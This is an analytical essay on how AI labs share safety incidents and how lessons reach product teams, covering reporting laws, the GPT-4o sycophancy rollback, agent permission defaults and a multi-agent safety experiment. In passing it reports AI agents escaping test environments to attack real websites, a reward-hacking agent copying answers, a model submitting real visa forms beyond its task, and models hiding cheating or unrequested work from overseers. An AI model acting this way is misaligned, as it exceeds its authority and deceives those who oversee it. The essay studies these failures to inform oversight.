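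In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company announced that they would use the Forum to share information about Chinese attempts to copy their technology, according to *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026) by FDD, a Washington think tank. This is weak evidence about whether labs will share their own mistakes, because all three benefit from stopping the copying without having to admit an error.

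Northgate's bug fits the agreement fairly well. It is a weakness that compromises a model's safety, and members may use what they receive to develop models more safely. If both labs are members and Northgate decides to tell the others, Kestrel could have a full description within days. But Northgate may prefer to say nothing, and Kestrel may not be a member. xAI isn't a member, and neither are the Chinese companies that make the best freely downloadable models. In May, the Forum was still working to extend sharing to other frontier companies.

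July's warning about Irregular's faulty exercises is known to have passed from Anthropic to Irregular and then to OpenAI. It may also have passed through the Forum, but the Forum's exchanges are confidential, so the public can't tell.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 is the first American law that requires AI labs to report safety incidents. Developers of the most powerful models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the lab was using the model internally (Goodwin, 2025). The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation (McGuireWoods, 2025). That is about 0.001% of the $81 billion that Anthropic raised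 when it went public in November, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

Other labs don't see the reports, which are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the office will send the legislature and the governor an anonymized yearly summary. The law, as reproduced by CounselStack, requires the office to leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. So the most Kestrel could learn about Northgate's bug from the summary is that some lab had some kind of incident the year before.

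Northgate might not have to report. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, and three require actual harm. The fourth requires that a model use deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face was the first serious test of this definition. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, by the legal researchers Arnold and Llerena (2026), concludes that the attack arguably fell outside it. The models may have been deceiving OpenAI or just using every available means to solve the task. The exercise wasn't designed to provoke an attack on a real company, so that condition probably held. But it's hard to show that an intrusion with little financial damage and no injuries raised the risk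 of a catastrophe. A catastrophe can mean more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told state lawmakers in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

Northgate's case is in one way closer to the fourth category, since its model has learned to hide something from the people monitoring it. Its lawyers could still argue that cheating on programming tasks is far from a catastrophe, and they might be right. Arnold and Llerena object that the law requires a company to report an incident only if it already knows how dangerous the incident is, although the purpose of reporting is to find that out.

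A lower reporting threshold might have helped last summer. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI staff saw models reaching the open internet from a supposedly closed test environment in late May, and that an alert in June didn't stop the exercise. If the law had covered such near misses, California would have received a report by mid-June under the 15-day deadline, nearly six weeks before the UK's AI Security Institute began its own exercise with open internet access. But the law wouldn't have required California to warn the institute.

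The Forum takes the opposite view of near misses. It wants governments to define reportable incidents narrowly and leave early warning signs to voluntary sharing, because a large number of minor reports could obscure the serious ones. It also fears that a lab will share less with the Forum if doing so might create a duty to tell a regulator. The number of reports seems manageable when only a handful of companies have to report and each report is a few sentences long. The possible loss of voluntary sharing is more serious, and the Forum probably knows how labs would react because they fund it.

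*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, defends the general design of SB 53. AI changes so fast that lawmakers could easily write the wrong rules into law, so SB 53 lets companies choose their own safety practices and collects evidence for later laws. It was therefore never meant to make labs copy each other's repairs. But it can't collect much evidence if it doesn't cover the best-known incident of its first year, and the report agrees that the state needs to hear about more serious incidents. In August, Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that OpenAI itself had asked for changes.

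The law had produced few visible results in its first eight months. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the same hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days, but it does not take effect until January 2027, so it has produced no reports. The RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both define a critical safety incident exactly as California does, so Northgate's lawyers could use the same argument in all three states.

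These laws also cover only the developers of the most powerful models. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) points out that researchers at the University of Toronto built a self-spreading computer worm that runs on freely available models. If someone misuses such a model, or a small company's agent goes wrong, no lab has to report it.

The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold. Companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk" must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Companies can sign a code of practice to help show that they comply. The code sets deadlines for the first report: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The office treats the reports as confidential.

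OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face attack, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. This is the clearest case of an incident law applying to one of the summer's break-ins. But the EU rules don't require an independent investigation, and GovAI notes that the public learned of these incidents from labs, victims, researchers and government testers.

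Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that similar future attacks may not be. One likely reason is that the Act's duties depend on a company putting a model on the European market. The Next Web notes that the rules may not cover the model that carried out most of the attack, presumably because OpenAI hadn't released it. Labs often use their strongest models internally first, so this could become a large gap in the rules.

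The Commission can do more with a report than California can. If a model poses a serious systemic risk, the Commission can require the company to reduce the risk or even withdraw the model. It would probably not receive a report about Northgate's bug, because the bug has caused no serious harm. Even if it received one, any order would apply to Northgate's model and not to Kestrel's.

### What labs announce themselves

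Most of what labs know about each other's incidents comes from public announcements. In September OpenAI described six more cases of unexpected or unauthorized behavior and promised to publish such reports regularly, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). In October Anthropic disclosed another case. During testing, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of an American visa form. When the copy didn't load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete applications between May and August, and the department didn't process any of them.

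The White House responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately. Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the White House's new AI task force then asked a defence official, Emil Michael, to design a process for reporting incidents to the federal government. Three federal agencies also published voluntary guidance on preparing for such incidents. At the end of November, companies still decided how, when and what to report, according to Fischer and Presta (2026) in *AI Goes Off Script*.

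An announcement can reach every lab in a day and include far more detail than California requires. Northgate could publish the bug, the dates, the affected model and the code for its check, and Kestrel could copy the check that afternoon. If Northgate instead published only one sentence in a long system card, Kestrel might not know where to look for the bug.

Publicizing an incident doesn't guarantee that other organizations will act on it. According to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, AI agents probed the research organization's website and impersonated its staff in October 2026, during a safety evaluation that involved the company Trajectory Labs. By then, four labs and a government institute had admitted that agents in their exercises had attacked real systems. It isn't clear whether a remedy from one of those cases would have prevented this one, but Trajectory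 had plenty of warning that agents under test may end up on real websites.

### Public databases of AI incidents

The AI Incident Database collects cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. Anyone can submit a case, and volunteer editors rely mainly on news stories. MIT runs a tracker that uses a language model to sort such cases by the type, severity and cause of the harm. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small trial of Claude Opus 4.6. After researchers refined its instructions, the model agreed with human reviewers at least as well as the reviewers agreed with each other on all five ways of sorting.

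The databases are open to everyone, including labs outside the Forum. But they contain only what somebody has made public, so Northgate's bug won't appear unless Northgate announces it or an employee talks to a journalist. News stories also tend to describe the damage rather than the faulty setting that caused it. An engineer at Kestrel who searched a database could learn that models sometimes hide their intentions, but not which part of the training software to check.

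### Reports from outside researchers

Outsiders find many flaws in AI models, but often don't know whom to tell or whether the company will welcome the report or ban their account. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, by Longpre and colleagues (2025), proposed borrowing some practices from software security. Researchers would report flaws on a standard form and follow agreed rules. Labs would accept reports about a wide range of problems, not just security holes, and promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith. A coordination centre would pass each report to every company whose product might share the flaw.

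The last idea matters most for spreading lessons, because a jailbreak that works on one lab's model often works on others. CERT/CC did something similar in April 2025, when it published a note on two jailbreaks that worked on products from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and others. The US government has since announced a vulnerability clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, but experts considered its promises overblown (Geller, 2026, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*).

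A coordination centre would work well for flaws visible from outside. In Northgate's case, a researcher might notice that the model cheats without saying so, and the centre could ask other labs to look for the same behavior. But the researcher can't see the training software, so the report would describe a symptom with several possible causes. Kestrel might respond with more honesty training and leave the bug in place. Even with a perfect report, a centre like CERT/CC can only ask a company to fix a flaw, and SGLang's maintainers left some of CERT/CC's messages unanswered.

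### Labs that test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results in August. Both loosened some outer safeguards on their models for these tests. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, while OpenAI's o3 did well. OpenAI found that, in a test of factual accuracy, Claude refused to answer up to 70% of questions when it was unsure. OpenAI's reasoning models refused far less often but made more mistakes.

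Each lab has tests that the other hasn't trained against or thought of. A lab that always looks for sycophancy in the same way will keep missing the cases its method can't detect, and an outsider may catch them quickly. The results were also specific enough to act on, because each was tied to a particular model and behavior.

But this was a voluntary exercise between two companies, and neither committed to changing a model because of what the other found. It also covered models already on sale. To notice the problem in Northgate's model, Kestrel would need to compare the model's reasoning with its actions, but labs usually show outsiders only a summary of the reasoning. Even if Kestrel discovered that Northgate's model hides its cheating, it might not think to check its own.

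### Government testers

Government institutes test models from several labs, so they can notice a pattern that no single lab sees. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 to test models before release, and already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the technology site Doolpa. The labs reportedly give it versions with the safeguards turned off. Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work.

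These tests have led to repairs. In 2025 CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session, and OpenAI says it fixed them within one business day. In such cases CAISI reports the flaw to the lab that made the model, and that lab fixes it. If CAISI saw the same hidden cheating in Northgate's and Kestrel's models, it could tell both labs.

It couldn't order either of them to do anything, though, since participation is voluntary. A tester who depends on a lab's goodwill for early access also has a reason to be discreet about what it finds. The evaluation criteria are sometimes secret too. The White House decided not to publish its framework for evaluating the most powerful models, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*.

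### Lawsuits and competition law

OpenAI's experience shows what a lab risks by being frank. In its technical report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI admitted that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings. In one example from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), an agent that was supposed to recreate a program instead broke into the original, copied the answer and received full credit. Other labs need details like this to check their own training, but the same details help anyone who wants to prove that OpenAI was careless. Alabama's attorney general sent the company a subpoena in the same week, and California's announced an investigation. By November, AI companies were facing lawsuits over loss of control of their models.

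Northgate's lawyers will have read about all this. They may advise the engineers to fix the bug and write down as little as possible.

The same fear can limit an investigation. OpenAI gave the research groups METR and Redwood Research access to study the attack, but Mission Local reports that they could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July and agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. They could explain much of what the agents did, but could say much less about why OpenAI's defences hadn't stopped the attack, which would probably have helped other labs more.

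A law could keep official reports on AI incidents from being used as evidence in damages lawsuits, as US law does with the NTSB's conclusions about aviation accidents. Victims could still prove the same facts in other ways. Full immunity would go too far, because a lab could then avoid paying for serious harm by reporting it promptly.

Competition law is a smaller obstacle to sharing lessons than to the strongest kind of cooperation, in which labs bind each other to act on them. Companies can get into legal trouble for exchanging prices or release plans, but a description of a bug in training software contains neither. The Forum has also set up legal arrangements to keep its exchanges within the law. But suppose Northgate, Kestrel and three other labs agreed not to release any model until all of them had added the new check. Regulators could see that as competitors agreeing to hold back products,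 even if the purpose was safety.

### The METR redactions

Labs also withhold information because rivals could use it. In October 2026, Anthropic gave METR unusually wide access to internal data so it could judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase probably came from AI's help with research.

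Readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) can see its conclusion but not most of the reasons for it. The report explains that Anthropic could remove any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could "accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

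There is a good case for these redactions. If a technique doubles the speed of AI research, publishing it could make every lab faster, and many people who worry about AI think labs are already moving too fast to keep their models safe. A lab that had to publish everything it showed an evaluator would also show the evaluator much less, and METR's readers learned more from a redacted assessment than they would have from no assessment.

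But the same redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. If researchers at other labs had seen the data, they might have disagreed with METR's interpretation or recognised the same signs in their own work.

The access still affected what the public knew. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, though it based this on what it expected from future models. The review may have influenced that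 statement. If so, it changed one lab's assessment of itself, but other labs had no duty to go through the same process.

Northgate has a much weaker case for secrecy. To warn Kestrel, it only has to explain that the scoring program could see the model's reasoning and how to check for this. A competitor would learn almost nothing from that about how to build a better model. A lab that treats everything about training as a trade secret will withhold lessons like this one along with the secrets worth keeping.

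### A warning without the method

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement on cryptography, the mathematics that protects data on the internet. Each had separately found weaknesses in some current methods while testing unreleased models. They told the US government before publishing. They didn't name the affected algorithms or explain how they found the weaknesses, but they said the newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, weren't affected. Both companies also brought forward their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

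Secrecy here protects everyone who still uses the old methods, because replacing cryptography across the internet takes years and criminals could start using a published attack at once. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public, a claim that would be hard to maintain if they released the details. But without the details, a bank can't tell whether its own systems use an affected algorithm, and independent mathematicians can't check the discovery or suggest a partial repair. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was valid. That gives readers a reason to believe the statement without seeing the mathematics.

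The warning is useful because a remedy already exists. A bank that has never heard of the weakness can protect itself by moving to the new standards sooner. Many AI failures have no such standard, so a warning without details worries other labs without making them safer. If Northgate announced only that it had found a serious problem in its training and urged others to be careful, Kestrel couldn't do much with that information.

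It therefore makes sense for a lab to decide separately how widely to share the fix, the cause and the method of attack. A lab that finds a jailbreak could tell other labs everything in confidence, and tell the public only that a flaw exists until the labs have fixed it. A lab has little reason to keep any details of a training bug secret if no outsider can exploit it.

### Does a report oblige anyone else to change?

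| Channel | Must a lab report? | Who can order repairs at that lab? | What does a rival lab receive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | No | Nobody | Details, if it is a member |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, if the incident meets the definition | Nobody, though the state can fine a lab that breaks its own safety plan | Nameless yearly totals, from 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Yes, for serious incidents | The Commission | Nothing automatically |
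| Public databases | No | Nobody | A summary, usually of news stories |
| Flaw disclosure | No | Nobody | A copy, if a coordinator sends one |
| Cross-lab tests | No | Nobody | Results for its own models, and whatever the labs publish |
| Government testers | No | Nobody | Results for its own models |

The EU comes closest to aviation's system, because a regulator receives the report and can act on it. But an FAA airworthiness directive binds even airlines that haven't had the problem, and no AI regulator issues comparable orders to labs. Kestrel could therefore receive and understand Northgate's report but decide it was too busy to act on it.

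More reporting might not help much with some failures. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, argues that cybersecurity standards several years old would have prevented the summer's failed tests. If so, the labs had the information they needed but didn't use it, like a company that knows about parameterized queries and still ships code vulnerable to SQL injection. Thallam still thinks Congress could reasonably set up a reporting system, and reports would at least show which old standards labs were ignoring.

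California may go further. In November Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations that the state set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout a model's development. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) also lists wider incident reporting and the power to order an emergency shutdown. None of this is law yet, but Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026).

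Baseline standards could provide the missing step. Northgate would report its bug, the state would add the check to the standard, and an independent tester would ask Kestrel to show that it had the check. The bug suits this approach because the remedy is precise and takes little effort. For sycophancy or deception, a regulator could require labs to measure the problem and publish the result, but it couldn't require a complete fix, because nobody has one. A rule written too early, like the FAA's first order on the 737 MAX, might also commit labs to a poor remedy.

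Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning their own standards body, which they hope to launch by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Such a body could make Northgate's check a condition of membership and would probably act faster than a legislature. But a lab that disliked a rule could presumably leave, and one that never joined wouldn't have to follow it.

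## How do safety lessons reach the teams that ship AI products?

A lab that learns from a rival still has to pass the lesson on to the people who build products. Some of them work inside the lab, on applications such as ChatGPT. Many more work at other companies that pay to use the lab's models, and they may never meet the researchers who tested those models.

Suppose Northgate's researchers find that its new model sometimes does more than the user asked and leaves the extra work out of its report. The widget shop is using that model to build an agent that answers customers and pays refunds. The finding could reach the shop through several channels:

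| Channel | What the shop receives | Can the shop ignore it? |
|---|---|---|
| System card | A long report on how the model did in tests | Yes |
| Developer documentation | Advice, such as having a person approve refunds | Yes |
| Usage rules | Conditions for using the model | Until Northgate notices |
| Release tests | A model that passed, or no model | No |
| Defaults in an agent kit | Software that asks for approval unless somebody changes a setting | Yes, with a little effort |

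The system card has the most detail, but it describes the model, not the shop's agent. For example, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. The shop can't work out from this how often a customer could talk its agent into an undeserved refund, because that also depends on the agent's instructions and tools. OpenAI also added a warning to the GPT-6 Astra card later, which a developer who read the card on its first day would have missed.

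Developers often copy the sample code in documentation and skip the text around it. If Northgate's sample pays refunds without human approval, a warning in the next paragraph probably won't help much. Usage rules work best against deliberate misuse, because Northgate can close the account of a customer who breaks them. They do little to stop a developer from forgetting to limit refunds.

Release tests are the strongest channel, because a product team can't ship a model that hasn't been released to it. But this works only if someone has turned the researchers' concern into a test and a bad result stops the release.

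### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains what went wrong.

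In training, OpenAI rates a model's answers with several reward signals. This update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. Another added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so the thumbs-up reward probably made the problem worse.

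OpenAI then ran automated tests of the model's behavior, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests could block a release, but they mostly covered malicious users who wanted help with something harmful. The company also had some tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block releases.

Experienced staff also tested the model by talking to it, a step OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". Some of them said its behavior "felt" slightly off. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some testers were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compares two versions by measures such as thumbs-up ratings, preferences between answers and usage. The small number of users who received the update seemed to like it.

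OpenAI's metrics were good, but some testers were uneasy. The company released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call".

The A/B test was a poor check on this change. Thumbs-up ratings had helped train the model and were also one of the test's measures of success. If people reward flattery, a more flattering model does better in both training and the test.

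People inside OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and the company's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. Its researchers were also studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model. But none of this work had become a release test, so the people deciding whether to ship had no sycophancy score.

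By Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was misbehaving. That night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It also announced changes to its release process:

- Problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality can now block a launch, even if the evidence is only testers' judgement and the A/B results look good.
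- Sycophancy tests become part of the release process.
- Hands-on testing gets more weight, and volunteers may sometimes try a model before launch.
- OpenAI announces even subtle updates and explains their known limitations.

The last change matters to anyone who relies on a model they don't control. OpenAI expected the April update to have subtle effects, so it didn't actively announce it, and it admitted that its release notes had too little detail about what had changed.

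The first promise is the hardest to keep. Testers probably have doubts about many updates that turn out to be fine, and OpenAI didn't say how often that happens. A company that blocked a launch whenever a tester had a vague doubt would release very little. Companies need a way to decide which doubts to investigate, and enough time before launch to investigate them.

### The model OpenAI shelved in 2026

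Seventeen months later, OpenAI did hold a model back over its behavior. It had planned to add GPT-6.1 Astra to ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October 2026, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026), but confirmed on 28 September that it wouldn't.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and telling users what work it had done. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that it did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations of these problems. Ray (2026) adds in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI saw what it considered high levels of deception, and that the model would go beyond a request without checking back.

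Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had also become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorized behavior. The two are hard to separate because an agent that keeps trying when something blocks it will finish more tasks, but will finish some of them in ways the user never allowed. For example, when Anthropic's model couldn't load a practice visa form, it filled in the real one.

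In 2026, OpenAI held back a model that was better at finishing tasks because of doubts about its behavior, though in 2025 it had let encouraging product results outweigh such doubts. After the GPT-4o update, it had promised to let concerns about behavior block a launch, but that promise may not be the reason for the 2026 decision. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. The company then paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, and restarted one large training run only on 28 August, under stricter requirements. Beaumont also notes that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. Releasing a model known to exceed its authority would have been awkward that week, even without the 2025 promise.

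The decision was also easier because GPT-6.1 Astra did badly in the tests themselves, whereas the GPT-4o update did well in its tests and only the testers' impressions counted against it. OpenAI's conduct in September therefore shows that it will act on a poor score, but not what it would do if the scores were good and a few experienced testers felt that something was wrong.

An AI company's own staff can use a model that is withheld from customers, and can build tools with it. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model before internal use, and began monitoring everything such models do, including their written reasoning. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and release to customers. So internal product teams also face a release test, though the company that runs the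 test also wants the product.

The simplest way for a safety lesson to reach the widget shop is for a lab to shelve a model that exceeds its instructions, since nobody at the shop has to read anything. But the shop can still choose another lab's model with the same problem.

### What agents may do without asking

The shop can also limit what its agent can do. An agent kit connects a model to tools such as a file editor or a payment system. When the model calls a tool, the kit can run the call, block it, or require a person's approval first. Most product teams will start with the kit's default behavior.

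The defaults of two popular programming agents and a common connection standard were quite different in late 2025:

| Kit or standard | What the agent could do without asking | How a developer could remove the protection |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code | Read the project's files, but not edit them or run most commands | Start it with `--dangerously-skip-permissions` |
| OpenAI's Codex, on the command line | Read and edit files and run commands inside the project folder, without internet access | Start it with `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox`, or just `--yolo` |
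| Model Context Protocol (MCP) | Whatever the application allowed | Build an application that never asks |

Claude Code relied mainly on a person to approve each risky step, and let the user grant standing permission for particular commands. Codex relied more on a sandbox, a restricted environment that stops the agent from reaching anything outside the project, and asked for approval when the agent needed to leave it. Anthropic added an optional sandbox that October. Both companies gave the option to bypass these safeguards an alarming name, as React did with its own bypass, but a developer could still use it with one line.

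MCP, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a standard way to connect models to outside tools. Its specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, but the standard can't force an application to ask for approval. One product that supports MCP may therefore ask the user before every payment, while another never does.

Kits for building finished products left more to the developer. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, the developer's functions ran whenever the model called them, unless the developer had added an approval step. If the shop supplied a `pay_refund` function without that step, the agent could pay refunds without anyone's approval. Companies change these defaults often, so a team should check them after each update.

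In February 2026, Anthropic published one of the few measurements of how people use such settings. New users of Claude Code let it approve all its own actions in about a fifth of sessions, and experienced users did so in over two-fifths. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, so they hadn't necessarily become careless. They may have been watching the work and stepping in when it went wrong, which can be more effective than approving a hundred harmless commands without reading them.

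These were mostly programmers at a keyboard, though, and there seems to be no comparable figure for finished products, where often nobody is watching. A shop's agent that answers customers at three in the morning is of little use if it has to wait for approval, so the developer will turn off the approval request, with good reason.

A limit in ordinary code works better there:

```
function pay_refund(order, amount):
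    if order.already_refunded + amount > 50:
        send_to_staff(order, amount)
    else:
        pay(order, amount)
```

The agent can call this function but can't change it. The limit counts earlier refunds on the same order, since otherwise a customer could persuade the agent to pay $50 ten times. A customer with many orders could still collect many small refunds, so the shop would probably want a daily limit too. The limit applies even if the model exceeds its instructions without reporting it, though it doesn't make the model more honest. It also stays in place when the shop switches to a newer model, provided nobody gives the agent another way to pay.

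### Security champions

Someone at the shop has to think to write that limit. Many software firms give this kind of job to a security champion, a developer on a product team who takes on extra responsibility for security. The champion looks at risky changes, talks to the firm's security specialists and reminds colleagues of what they agreed to do.

Having a champion on each team should help with several causes of recurring flaws. A champion can maintain the list of functions, such as `recv_pyobj()`, whose use needs a second opinion. On an AI product, a champion could read the system card, look for later corrections, and check which actions the agent can take unattended. Appointing champions costs much less than hiring a security engineer for every team.

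The evidence that security champions reduce flaws is weak. BSIMM, a long-running industry survey, records which security activities companies carry out, and those with champions tend to carry out more of them. But a company that cares about security is likely to appoint champions and carry out the other activities too. The survey also doesn't measure whether the companies' products have fewer flaws, such as SQL injection. As with training, a fair test would give champions to randomly chosen teams and compare them with the rest, and nobody seems to have published one.

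Most champions also have features of their own to finish, and a champion may be able to object to a release but not stop it. When a champion leaves, the team loses whatever that person hadn't turned into a test or a build rule.

### A safety lead in a team of AI agents

Researchers can run the missing experiment on AI agents because they can set up the same team dozens of times and change only who is responsible for safety. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) did this with five of Anthropic's Claude models.

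In their first task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, but the budget covered treatment for only 14, so the agents had to choose between leaving patients with sepsis untreated and going over budget.

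The researchers compared one agent working alone with a team of nine, in which a manager split the work among eight programmers who couldn't talk to each other. They ran most combinations of model and team about 30 times. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

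The models ranked very differently on a second task, in which agents built a program to recommend 50 news articles, with one target for views and another for limiting misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the others ranged from 12 to 17. The misinformation target of 5% was impossible to meet, because only half of the 90 test articles were genuine and any list of 50 was at least 10% misinformation. Single agents and teams both faced this limit, so their results can still be compared. A product team therefore can't predict how a group of agents will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from the same group's behavior on another task.

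To find out why teams did worse, the researchers had another model read the transcripts of the sepsis runs. Teams tested the finished program on real data less often than agents working alone, noticed less often that it was missing sick patients, and tried less often to fix the problem when they did notice. An agent working alone had nobody else to leave these jobs to. Social psychologists call the tendency to leave a job to others diffusion of responsibility, and first studied it in bystanders who failed to help in an emergency.

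Across the models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team on average. Among runs that were alike in testing, noticing and attempting a fix, the gap shrank to about 4 points, so these behaviors seem to account for most of it. The model that read the transcripts had each run's final result beforehand, which could have influenced its judgements, although it had to support each one with a quotation. On the news task, the same behaviors consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

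The researchers then tried to make the teams safer:

| Change to the team | Effect |
|---|---|
| Agents review one another's work, even with safety in mind | Unreliable |
| A group chat | Helped somewhat with two models on the sepsis task |
| Every programmer is responsible for the safety of the whole program | Unreliable |
| Programmers must report safety concerns to the manager | Unreliable |
| One programmer is the safety lead and may change any file | Often helped |
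| The manager writes a safety document first | Helped a little, inconsistently |
| A safety lead and a safety document | The most reliable |

On the sepsis task, the last arrangement raised the score by 32 points on average, more than the 24-point advantage of a single agent. It also worked in most cases on the news task, though a gap of 8 points remained for Opus 4.6. Teams with a lead tested more and found more problems. The document hardly changed how often agents tested, but it appears to have made each agent more cautious in its own part of the program.

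Srinivasan and colleagues also had agents write consulting proposals, some for ordinary clients and some for unethical ones, such as one that wanted to get around sanctions. When an ethics lead had authority over the rest of the team, the Opus 4.1 team's proposals scored higher on ethics than a single agent's. For the other models, the gap between team and single-agent scores was smaller to begin with.

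Making one agent responsible for safety often worked, while making everyone responsible didn't work reliably. This result may not carry over to human security champions, even though the idea came from research on people, because the safety lead in the experiment had advantages that a human champion rarely has. It could rewrite any colleague's code without negotiating, it had no competing deadline, and it couldn't damage its career by delaying a release. Its colleagues were copies of the same model, so it never had to persuade someone from another department who saw the problem differently.

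People also react to roles in ways these agents may not. Once a company appoints a champion, other developers may decide that security is the champion's job. But a person can remember last year's mistake, while the agents in these experiments began each run without having worked together. The results also come from one company's models, so another lab's agents might respond differently.

The experiment is more useful to human teams as a hint that people who find problems may need the authority to fix them. Telling agents to report concerns to the manager didn't reliably close the gap, but giving one agent the power to fix what it found often did. The testers who thought the GPT-4o update felt slightly off could report a concern but couldn't decide whether to launch.
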